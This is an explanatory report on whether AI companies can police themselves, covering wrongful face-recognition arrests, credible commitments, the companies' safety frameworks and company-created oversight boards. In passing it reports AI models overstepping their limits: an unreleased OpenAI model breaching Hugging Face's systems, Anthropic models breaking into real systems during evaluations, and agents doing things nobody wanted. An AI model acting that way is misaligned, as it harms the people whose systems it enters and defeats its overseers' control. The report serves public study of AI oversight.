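# Can AI companies police themselves? Independent oversight, auditing and redress for harm

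## AI harms, the people they fall on, and the ways to govern them

AI governance is the set of rules that limit how companies build and use artificial intelligence, together with the people and institutions that apply them. Some of these rules are laws, but many are policies that companies wrote for themselves and can change. Whether such a policy protects anyone depends on who notices when the company breaks it, what consequences the company faces, and whether the people harmed have somewhere to seek redress.

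### Who is involved

In July 2025 police in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother, over a series of bank thefts around Fargo, North Dakota. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) takes most of its account from the lawsuit Lipps has since filed, which says she had never been to North Dakota. A woman had used a fake ID at several banks. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo used face recognition software, which compares a picture with a large store of photographs and returns likely matches. The software returned Lipps's social media photo as a possible lead. A Fargo detective then requested a warrant for Lipps's arrest without, she alleges, investigating properly. She stayed in jail until Christmas Eve, by which time prosecutors had seen bank records that put her in Tennessee when the thefts took place.

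The company that built the software is the developer. The West Fargo police department, which put it to use, is the deployer, and the investigator who ran the search is the user. Lipps is the affected person, meaning someone for whom an AI system's output has consequences, whether or not she used the system. The Fargo detective fits none of these roles neatly. He acted on a lead from another department, and Lipps doesn't accuse him of running the software himself. As this case shows, the person affected by an AI system's output may be several steps removed from the company that made the system.

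Lipps had no contract with that company. The police were its customer, and a customer can sue for breach of contract or take its business elsewhere. A developer has little commercial reason to worry about a stranger in another state unless her case embarrasses its paying customers. Her lawsuit names the city of Fargo and the detective as defendants, but not the software's maker.

Lipps at least found out that software had played a part, but many affected people don't. Incident 1697 on the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page concerns a police officer in Costa Mesa, California, who reportedly used a network of licence-plate readers to track a woman he was seeing and her other partners. Drivers have no contract with the maker of those cameras and can't tell who is looking them up. Similarly, someone who gets a rejection letter from a bank or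 an employer doesn't see the scoring system that may have produced it.

With chatbots, these roles overlap. OpenAI is both the developer and the deployer of ChatGPT, and the user is often the affected person too. But OpenAI's decisions about ChatGPT can affect people whether or not they use it. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. OpenAI's systems had flagged her ChatGPT account months earlier, after she discussed gun violence with the chatbot. *AI GOVERNANCE* (2026), a CIVICUS LENS interview with the AI policy researcher Caio Machado, recounts that staff reviewed the account and banned it but did not tell the police.

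### Three kinds of harm

The harm to Lipps fell on one named person, on a known date, through a decision that somebody can review. The remedy, meaning what the harmed person receives, can be a corrected decision, compensation, an apology or a change of practice, and a person can get one without the others. Nearly a year after her release, Lipps has a corrected decision, because prosecutors dropped the charges, but little else. *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026) reports that the police chief at the time later admitted errors and apologised to the community, but not to her. Her lawyers asked for a specific statement that she had nothing to do with the thefts, and as of September they had not received one. She is claiming $10 million. The city denies her allegations and has asked the judge to dismiss the case permanently, according to Electric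 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

Money could replace the car and perhaps the home that she says she lost while in jail, but no court can return the months she spent there. Even harms that look easy to undo can persist. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes a wrongly arrested man in Jacksonville whose case cost him $45,000 and led a court to separate him from his daughter. A judge ordered the authorities to expunge the case from his record, but a police report survived.

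CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in recent years. That is few compared with the number of arrests police make, but the count can include only cases in which somebody discovered that a match led to the arrest.

Other harms are slight for each person but large in total. Machado gives the example of software that detects hate speech. Studies have found that some of these systems disproportionately flag African American English as offensive. Suppose such a filter wrongly removes 2% of posts by speakers of that dialect and 1% of posts by everyone else. A speaker whose post is removed cannot tell whether the cause was bias or ordinary error. Only someone with records for both groups can compare the rates and detect the bias.

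Small financial losses raise the same problem. If a faulty system overcharges a million people by $20 each, the total is $20 million, yet hardly anyone will give up a day to recover $20. A procedure that relies on individual complaints will therefore miss most of this harm. To remedy it, somebody has to test the system, order a correction, and have the company review its past decisions and repay people without waiting for them to ask. The company can't make these repayments if it kept no record of those decisions.

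These two kinds of harm can overlap. Machado also cites a warning from the UN human rights office about repeated automated denials of benefits, which can leave people struggling to understand or challenge the decisions. A wrongly refused benefit may be disastrous for a household but too small to notice in the agency's statistics. Such cases need both an individual appeal and a correction to the system.

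Catastrophe is harm too large for anyone to remedy afterwards, such as mass deaths or the long failure of a country's power supply. A clear example is hard to give. The theft of more than $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance comes close in financial terms. Constantin (2026) reports in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* that the FBI blames North Korean hackers, who security experts believe use AI to research their targets and trick people into letting them in. But AI played at most a supporting part in the theft, and an exchange can survive losing money, unlike a city that loses its water.

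The worry is about future harm. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports research on attacks against such targets. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) cites an Axios count of incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Most of those incidents are not known to have caused any real-world harm, so the count is better evidence that agents often do things nobody wanted than that a disaster is close. People in and around the industry disagree sharply about how close one is. In September 2026, Bilal Chughtai, a former Google DeepMind researcher, wrote that AI might kill everyone and that time to prevent it could be running out. President Trump called such warnings "hoaxes" the same day.

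Whoever is right about the odds of a catastrophe, damages could not make up for one, because nobody can compensate the dead and a company can't pay out more than it owns. Once a possible loss exceeds the company's whole worth, a larger loss would not increase what it has to pay, so the threat of damages gives it no further reason to be careful. Catastrophes therefore have to be prevented, by testing systems before release and giving someone the power to block a release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued that accidents with any new technology are unavoidable, and that the industry should report them openly and learn from the small ones in time to avoid the big ones. That is sensible advice for face recognition or chatbots, but it can prevent a catastrophe only if smaller, similar accidents happen first.

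### Four arrangements

Rules against these harms can come from the company, from its industry, from the state, or from some mixture.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-governance | The company | Its own staff, or outsiders it picks | Its own management |
| Industry self-regulation | Companies in the industry, jointly | A body they set up | The same body, with whatever penalties the members accept |
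| Co-regulation | An industry or private body, under powers given by law | That body, with a public authority supervising | That body, with the public authority behind it |
| Public regulation | A legislature or public agency | The agency | The agency and the courts |

The Tumbler Ridge case shows how self-governance works. OpenAI decided how alarming a conversation must be before it calls the police, and its staff applied that threshold. The people suing the company allege that its leaders overruled employees who wanted to call. OpenAI has since changed the threshold and says it would report the same activity today. A company can rewrite a policy quickly, which is an advantage when Canada still has no binding AI law. But Machado points out that OpenAI can change the threshold again, and that its pledge gives no independent body the power to review a decision or punish a lapse. OpenAI says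 it made over 200 referrals to police in the third quarter of 2026, but outsiders can't judge whether that is too few or too many without knowing how many threats it missed and how many harmless users it reported.

A company's pledge binds only that company. Industry self-regulation is meant to fix this by having members write common rules, so that no member loses business to a less careful one. However, the largest members may write rules that suit themselves. Co-regulation keeps the industry's expertise but adds oversight by a public authority. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, is usually called a self-regulator, but it is an example of co-regulation because it works under a federal agency.

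Public regulation does not need a special AI law. British Columbia's privacy commissioner, an independent public official, is examining how OpenAI handled personal information in the Tumbler Ridge case and has ordered the company to produce documents. OpenAI is challenging the order. It can contest the commissioner's powers, but it can't change them the way it changes its own threshold. The arrangements overlap in this case, because OpenAI's policy and the commissioner's powers both apply to the same conduct.

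### What "oversight" consists of

Oversight is at least five separate jobs, though people often speak of it as one thing that a company either has or lacks. A second wrongful arrest helps to tell these jobs apart. In 2024 police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud after a face recognition match, and prosecutors dropped the charges once he showed that he had not been at the bank. According to his complaint, the police department in Florence, Kentucky, already had a policy that such a match is only a lead and can't establish identity on its own.

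- **Setting standards** means writing a rule like that one. Florence had done it.
- **Checking** means finding out whether people follow the rule before anything goes wrong, for instance by pulling a sample of cases and looking for other evidence besides the match.
- **Investigating** starts from a particular failure and works out who did what, which takes access to files and witnesses.
- **Deciding complaints** means ruling on whether this person suffered a wrong.
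- **Ordering repair** means making somebody pay, correct a record or change a practice.

The last two are separate jobs, because an office may have the authority to find that a complainant is right but no authority to make anyone act on the finding. Osorio has had to seek both a finding and its enforcement in court. In November 2026 a federal judge let his suit against the detective go ahead, holding that the Constitution forbids arrests that rest on an uncorroborated AI conclusion, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The ruling came about two years after the arrest and did not decide the case.

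A body can do the first two jobs and still leave a harmed person without a remedy. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published principles for trustworthy AI. It also does some light checking. Developers of advanced systems can submit reports on how they manage risk, and a monitor documents AI incidents worldwide to give governments evidence. This work may well prevent some harm. But if Lipps found her own arrest in the monitor, the entry would be evidence for policymakers. Neither the principles, the company reports nor the monitor would give her a ruling on her case or an order to clear her name.

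### The dispute in late 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on an industry standards body, an idea that came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026) reported that Hassabis wants the body to test the most powerful systems before release. He expects the industry to provide most of the money, because such testing takes scarce talent and a great deal of computing power. According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), the companies would have preferred a body under federal oversight, but a draft executive order stalled inside the Trump administration. They now intend to set it up without the government and have provisionally named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

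The critics want different things. Senator Bernie Sanders says that tech leaders can't be trusted to keep their pledges and wants binding international rules. Twenty-one countries and the European Union have called for international oversight of the most advanced systems. The campaigners in Common Dreams' *Advocates Say Last Thing That Should Be Allowed Is Letting Billionaire Tech* (2026) want lawmakers to take their advice from independent experts. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, agrees that AI needs guardrails but accuses the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. As a competitor, Gomez has a commercial interest in saying so, but his objection is the hardest to resolve under Hassabis's plan. The companies that can afford serious testing are the same ones it is supposed to restrain, and whoever provides most of an oversight body's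 budget can pressure it.

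## When a company's promise to restrain itself can be believed

SAFA does not exist yet. For now the public mostly relies on individual companies' promises about their own conduct, and some of those promises are much more reliable than others. Economists call a promise a credible commitment if the promiser will still find it worthwhile to keep when doing so means giving something up, regardless of how sincere it sounded. A company can easily keep a pledge to test a model before release while no rival is close. The pledge is credible only if the company would still find it worthwhile to finish the tests when a rival is about to launch.

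### What it takes for a promise to hold

Suppose a company in that position would earn an extra $50 million by skipping the remaining tests. If somebody finds out, cancelled contracts, fines and lost goodwill will cost it $100 million. It puts the chance of discovery at 0.2, or one in five. The promise holds if

chance of discovery × loss if discovered ≥ gain from breaking the promise.

The left side is $20 million, which is less than $50 million. On average the company would gain $30 million by breaking its promise, so it is not credible. An auditor could make the promise credible by raising the chance of discovery to 0.6, and a regulator or court could do so by raising the loss to $300 million.

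| Situation | Gain from breaking | Chance of discovery | Loss if discovered | Expected loss | Credible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $50m | 0.2 | $100m | $20m | No |
| Better detection | $50m | 0.6 | $100m | $60m | Yes |
| Heavier loss | $50m | 0.2 | $300m | $60m | Yes |
| Better detection, but a rival close behind | $80m | 0.6 | $100m | $60m | No |

Larger losses for breaking a promise and better detection work equally well in theory but not in practice. A company can't lose more than it owns, while better detection requires someone with the access and skill to look.

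These numbers are invented, and real executives rarely know theirs to within a factor of three. Some also keep promises because they think they should, which has the same effect in the formula as a smaller gain from cheating. The formula is still useful for working out whether a change in circumstances makes a company more or less likely to keep its promise.

It has one large gap, though, because a company that wrote its own rule can change it openly instead of breaking it in secret. It can then release the model the next day. Everyone will notice, but there is no breach to punish, and the company loses only some goodwill. If that goodwill is worth $15 million, a $50 million gain will tempt the company to change the rule, however good its auditors are. So for its promise to be believable, the company must have enough to lose from changing the rule as well as from breaking it. In AI companies'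 record so far, changes to the rules have mattered more than secret breaches.

### Reputation and rivals

If no law stands behind a promise, most of the loss from breaking it has to come from future business. Suppose a reputation for carefulness brings a company $10 million a year, and the company discounts future income at 10% a year, so a dollar next year is worth about 91 cents today. If it expects to keep earning that money indefinitely, its reputation is worth $100 million now, which is the loss in the example. But if it expects the contest with its rivals to be over in three years, only three years of that income count, worth about $25 million today. With a one-in-five chance of discovery, the expected loss then falls to $5 million.

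Some people who follow the industry reason this way. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a reader called Afterimage doubts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would announce a mostly fake pause, because he would lose trust for very little gain. The reader makes an exception for the last few months before superintelligence, but that is when a broken promise could do the most damage.

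Competition raises the other side of the formula, the gain from breaking the promise, because a company with a close rival loses more customers with each week of delay. In the table's last row, the gain rises from $50 million to $80 million, and detection that was good enough for the smaller gain no longer is. Safeguards also have running costs. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. On a project with $250 million of computing, that would come to $50 million, which a less careful competitor would save.

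### The case for self-governance

Defenders of self-governance can accept all of this and still have a good case. The people who train a model learn what it can do months before anyone else, and a regulator can't assess a model it doesn't know exists. In 2026, for example, OpenAI itself determined that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also disclosed that another unreleased model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

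But inside knowledge is patchier than this suggests, because a company can miss problems it hasn't looked for. It was only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach that Anthropic found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during evaluations. Inside knowledge supports the case for self-governance because it makes a company the best judge of its own conduct, but it also makes it hard for anyone else to catch the company out.

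A better argument for self-regulation is that companies can act faster than legislatures. Within the summer, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos (2026) call the mismatch between technology and legislation structural, because by the time lawmakers have responded to one generation of a technology, companies have moved on to the next. Both sit on the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions, so they have a stake in company-created oversight. But they don't treat it as a replacement for law, which they think should set the baseline and the penalties.

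A company can loosen its rules as fast as it tightens them. The slowness of legislation is also a weaker argument against regulation when a law doesn't specify technical safeguards. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The company still writes the technical content and can revise it quickly, while the state punishes departures from it. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to explain how its practices line up with that act and with the European Union's code of practice. The penalty in California is at most $1 million per violation, which by itself would not deter a breach worth $50 million to the company, though a public finding would cost the company more than the fine. The act also leaves a company mostly free to change its framework, provided that it publishes the new version and its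 reasons.

That leaves reputation, on which Amodei bases most of his defence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he concedes that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. In the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he contrasts this with a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices put pressure on the rest. In hiring, for example, he asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so.

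This is a real mechanism, and skilled researchers are scarce enough for it to matter. But the evidence for it here is one chief executive's account of his own company, and it can only work for practices that job candidates can see. They can read a published risk report, but they can't tell whether staff ran the tests as carefully in a bad month as in a good one. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But *Who* Should Pace the Frontier?*, goes further and argues that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned at all. That seems too strong, since the two plainly coincide some of the time. Karpf's narrower point is harder to answer. Amodei compares independent monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision, but bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties.

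### What happened in the chemical industry

Other industries have tried self-regulation for long enough to produce data on it. The best-studied programme is Responsible Care, which the main American chemical trade association adopted in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people. Members had to accept codes on pollution, safety and dealings with neighbours. For its first decade or so, the programme had no outside certification and no explicit penalties for members who ignored the codes.

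Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed about 3,600 American chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic releases that each facility had to report to the government. They weighted the chemicals by how poisonous they are and compared each facility's releases with what would be normal for its size and line of business. Members of Responsible Care were dirtier than comparable non-members and improved more slowly after the programme began.

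Dirty companies may have had the most reason to join, so the study could have picked up this difference and not an effect of the programme. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger addressed this problem in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), which compared plants from 1988 to 2001 and corrected statistically for which firms chose to take part. They estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the programme. Over the same period, pollution across all the plants fell by about 4% a year. Both studies use self-reported figures, so if members reported more honestly than non-members, they would look dirtier relative to non-members than they were.

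Voluntary programmes can't simply be dismissed as a sham, though. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), the same two economists found nearly the opposite result for accidents. Participation cut them by roughly three a year for every 100 plants, a fall of about 69%.

The credibility condition suggests why one programme might do both. An explosion is hard to hide, and it wrecks the company's own equipment and injures its own workers. A gradual chemical release mostly harms people outside the plant, and few of them can trace an illness to it. Companies therefore had a self-interested reason to follow the safety codes that they lacked for the pollution codes. Neither paper tests this explanation directly, but it fits the results better than the idea that companies are simply sincere or insincere. If it carries over to AI, voluntary rules should work best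 against failures that embarrass the company in public, like the Hugging Face breach. They should work least well against problems such as a filter that wrongly removes a few more posts from one group than from another.

### When self-regulation changes conduct

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel asked under what conditions companies keep promises to regulate themselves. They studied American industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. The federal environmental agency offered lighter penalties to facilities that checked themselves for violations and reported what they found. Accepting the offer amounted to a public commitment to self-regulate, and Short and Toffel examined whether compliance then improved.

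It did so more often where regulators were already watching the facility and its competitors closely, as the formula predicts. If inspectors watch the whole industry, a firm that keeps its promise has less reason to fear that a rival is gaining by cheating.

Facilities were more likely to follow through when they had committed themselves without an explicit threat of sanctions, although a simple reading of the formula suggests that a threat should only help. Short and Toffel argue that a heavy-handed threat can undermine a firm's own motive to behave well. The firms that volunteered unprompted may also have been the ones that intended to comply. Either way, the finding supports inspecting every company regularly rather than threatening a particular company into signing a commitment.

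Facilities with a poor record of compliance were significantly less likely to keep their commitments, which counts against the hope that a pledge will reform a careless company. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can make use of a firm's good motives but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

### How AI companies have scored

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary AI commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues used a detailed scoring scheme to grade each company on what it had publicly disclosed about meeting them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half.

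The companies scored lowest on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. The average was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. A company that scored zero may have protected its weights well and chosen not to describe how. But the public can't distinguish it from a company that left its weights unprotected, so an outsider had almost no chance of noticing if a company broke this promise. All sixteen had made the same commitments, with no penalties for breaking them, so something other than the pledge explains why some disclosed so much more than others.

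### Safety frameworks and the power to amend them

The most detailed promises are in the companies' safety frameworks, which set out what each company will do as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023. Its central promise, which the 2024 revision kept, was not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, regardless of what other companies did.

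The company gave up that promise on 24 February 2026. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates plans that the company expects to carry out whatever its rivals do from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. The company argues that if one developer stops while the rest continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its influence. An executive put it more bluntly, telling Semafor that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member wrote of no longer "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

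The phrase comes from the story of Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him up so that he could hear the Sirens without steering the ship onto the rocks. He did it because he knew he would want to change his mind. The timing of Anthropic's change matters here because, by the company's own account, the situation it feared, in which it paused and others raced ahead, had not yet arisen. It concluded that the promise would probably become too hard to keep, and withdrew it before that happened.

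A company that knows it won't keep a promise does better to say so than to leave everyone relying on it. Analysts at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, first reacted rather negatively to the change, but GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also stresses that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay, is more concerned with trust. It notes that Holden Karnofsky, who pressed for the new approach and thinks the earlier strategy of specific commitments was a mistake, was not at Anthropic when the company made them. Employees, customers and legislators may have acted on a promise that Anthropic has since replaced with what it describes as a set of goals.

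Some of Anthropic's promises remain, but with conditions. If it has or nearly has a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it promises to delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make that argument, it promises to match their level of protection, again delaying if necessary. If only one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it promises to make a significant effort to copy it, but not necessarily to delay.

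A conditional promise can be more credible than an unconditional one, because the company has to keep it only when doing so won't hand the market to a careless competitor. The difficulty is showing that the conditions are met. Anthropic's first condition, a clear lead over its competitors, will seldom apply, since Amodei himself says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The second, that its serious competitors are also careful, fails if even one of them is careless or too secretive for others to tell. The industry usually has several close rivals, some more careful than others, and in that situation Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause.

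The new policy does more than the old one to expose breaches. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and share an unredacted copy with at least 200 employees. It may not use contracts to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. Concealing a breach is much riskier when that many informed people are free to talk. If the company justifies going ahead largely by arguing that rivals pose similar risks anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold it to its mission, must both approve.

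The policy is still easy to amend. The board can change it after consulting the trust, and Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. Several of the changes tightened it, including one in April that gave the trust a say over outside reviewers. But an earlier revision, on 14 May 2025, narrowed a security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Eight days later the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic's stated reason was that few employees could steal a model and that theft was not the most likely route to misuse. That may well be right, but when a company can loosen a standard days before it has to meet it, outsiders must rely heavily on its good faith.

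OpenAI's equivalent is its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks a few dangerous abilities, including help with biological and chemical weapons. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and assess that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

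An outsider can readily verify only one of these conditions, the public acknowledgement. OpenAI judges whether the others are met. One bad release by another company can start the process of relaxing OpenAI's rules, so anyone who wants to rely on the framework has to guess how the least careful serious competitor will behave. Anthropic's argument for its conditional promises has the same structure. If every company reserves the right to loosen its rules in response to the laxest, the industry's protections can weaken step by step even if each company behaves reasonably by its own standards.

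OpenAI acted better in 2026 than the clause might lead one to expect. On 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The label obliged the company to add stronger safeguards before release, so a company that didn't take its framework seriously would have had a strong reason to find that the model fell just short.

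The episode doesn't settle how firm the framework is. It came after a breach had already put the company under scrutiny, when ignoring its own threshold would have been unusually damaging to its reputation. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time, saying that models were reaching levels that had been only hypothetical when much of the document was written in 2023. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company disbanded the team responsible for applying the framework in July. OpenAI says the team still exists, and outsiders can't tell from published documents which account is right.

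### The Dumfries House Principles

On 4 December 2026 King Charles hosted a reception at Buckingham Palace for the newest set of AI promises, the Dumfries House Principles. They grew out of a meeting he held in Scotland in September and confidential talks afterwards. Participants came from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). The foundation, which ran the talks, says the aim is not to prescribe a regulatory system.

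Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists all ten principles and finds no penalties and no body to check compliance. One principle reads "Prudence at the frontier is common sense", and another holds that power "should not be unaccountable". It is hard to imagine an act that every reasonable observer would call a breach of either, and if nobody can identify a breach, auditors cannot discover one, however many there are.

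The notes beneath the principles contain at least one promise that has more substance and could be checked. According to Thesis9, they call for a human to hear appeals when AI has played a part in a high-stakes decision, such as one about someone's medical care, schooling or court case. But hospitals, courts, schools and police forces make most of these decisions, and the firms at the palace mostly sell to those institutions. If the principles had existed in 2025, they would not have bound the police who arrested Angela Lipps.

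It isn't entirely clear who made the promise. The Ditchley Foundation names people who took part, while LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, follows the BBC in calling the companies signatories. Thesis9 fairly points out that a campaigner or a regulator can now quote the principles against a company that removes a route to human appeal. The company would then lose somewhat more by behaving badly, though probably not much more.

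Under the September agreement between the White House and leading developers, LaCasse reports, companies are to set up internal safety teams and arrange outside evaluation by 31 December 2026. Internal controls and independent compliance committees are due a month later. Nobody has said what will happen to a company that misses a deadline. Still, on 1 January anyone will be able to ask whether a company has an outside evaluator and get a yes or no answer.

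### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei's November essay offers a different kind of evidence because it reports a sacrifice, not just an intention. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from vast amounts of text. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its makers intend, and to guard its weights better. No security incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that the company would extend it if needed.

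A sacrifice is evidence that a company cares because a company that was only pretending would be unwilling to make it. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are so close together, but investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares, which had been on the market for less than two weeks, rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's price is weak evidence, and the essay contained plenty besides the delay. If the rise did reflect the delay, it would support Amodei's claim that the market rewards careful companies. But it would also mean that the delay was not much of a sacrifice, and so tells us little about what Anthropic would do if caution required a larger one.

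How much the delay sets the company back is a separate question from how much it benefits everyone else. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer slowdown, used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect of the six-week delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, a figure the group thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because only pretraining stopped, while research, which drives most of the progress in the model, continued.

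By the same estimates, a less eye-catching measure in the essay matters more. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to help develop better ones. Doing this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of office work by three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that the uncertainty around all these medians is wide. Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment and can end it.

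It is also unclear whether anyone could tell a real delay from a convenient one. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes asks whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computers to the next stage of work on them, as it would have done anyway. Another reader replies that the statement was so public that somebody inside would expose a fake. That is plausible, especially given the company's rules about employees who speak up. Anthropic has begun to admit evaluators with the same access as employees, and they could give a firmer answer if they were free to publish it.

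Even a costly, useful and verified delay would not be a credible commitment, because Anthropic had not committed to it beforehand; it decided to wait and then told the public. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made this point about an earlier round of pauses when he asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the leading companies instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down" (Fortune, 2026). Until February, Anthropic's policy had at least set out in advance what would oblige it to stop. The next time its safeguards fall behind its models, outsiders will have to wait for the company to announce what it has decided.

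## What makes an oversight body independent, and how company-created boards measure up

A company can bind itself more firmly by handing some decisions to outsiders. If Anthropic's policy allowed an outside body to order a pause, that body could act without waiting for the company to announce one. Several technology companies have set up boards, councils and trusts with some power over company decisions, though usually much less than the power to order a pause. How far such a body restrains the company depends on whether the company can take the power back once a decision hurts its business.

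A body can be called an ethics board without being independent. Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* defines one as "a collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior", and a panel of the chief executive's friends could fit that description. An independent oversight body has to be free of the company's control in several respects, and seven questions cover most of them.

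### Seven tests

1. Who appoints the members? A company that picks them all can choose people who already agree with it, and then never needs to put pressure on anyone.
2. Who can remove them, and on what grounds? Members who could lose their seats over an unwelcome ruling will think about that before they rule.
3. Who pays, and can the payer stop? Money that the company has handed over for good gives it less of a hold than money it decides on every year.
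4. Who sets the scope? Whoever decides which matters the body may examine can keep the awkward ones away from it.
5. Who controls the information? Members can't object to something they have never heard of.
6. Does the company have to obey? Some bodies can give orders and others can only advise.
7. Can the company close the body or bypass it? A body with binding powers has no effect on a decision that the company makes without it.

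A board can pass most of these tests and still achieve very little. Suppose a company that sells software for ranking job applicants sets up a review board of retired judges. A bar association picks the judges, nobody can dismiss them, and their pay comes from an endowment. They can demand any record in a case before them, and the company is bound by contract to obey their rulings and cannot close the board. But the judges see only the complaints that the company's own complaints staff decide raise "a question of fairness". In one year, 1,000 rejected applicants have valid complaints. The staff forward 50 of them and the judges decide 45 correctly, so only 45 of the 1,000 applicants get a correct ruling.

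share of wrongs corrected = share that reach the board × share it decides correctly × share of rulings the company obeys = 0.05 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.045

This board would score six out of seven if each test were worth one point, yet 955 of the 1,000 applicants get nothing. The factors multiply, so high scores on the others can't make up for a near-zero on one.

No real institution is completely independent. Legislatures, for instance, set the budgets and jurisdiction of courts and can change both. A court is still independent of the company it is judging because the company has no say in either. The seven tests therefore concern control by the company under scrutiny, and a body can depend on someone else and still pass.

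### How Meta's Oversight Board works

The most developed body of this kind is Meta's Oversight Board, which has been deciding cases for almost six years. Aswad, Carozza and two colleagues, who co-chair the board, give an insiders' account of its origins in *Why Don’t All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?*. By 2018 Meta, then called Facebook, faced scandals over privacy and election interference and allegations of involvement in human rights abuses. It was also deciding alone what billions of people could post. The board was meant to make the hardest of those decisions in the company's place.

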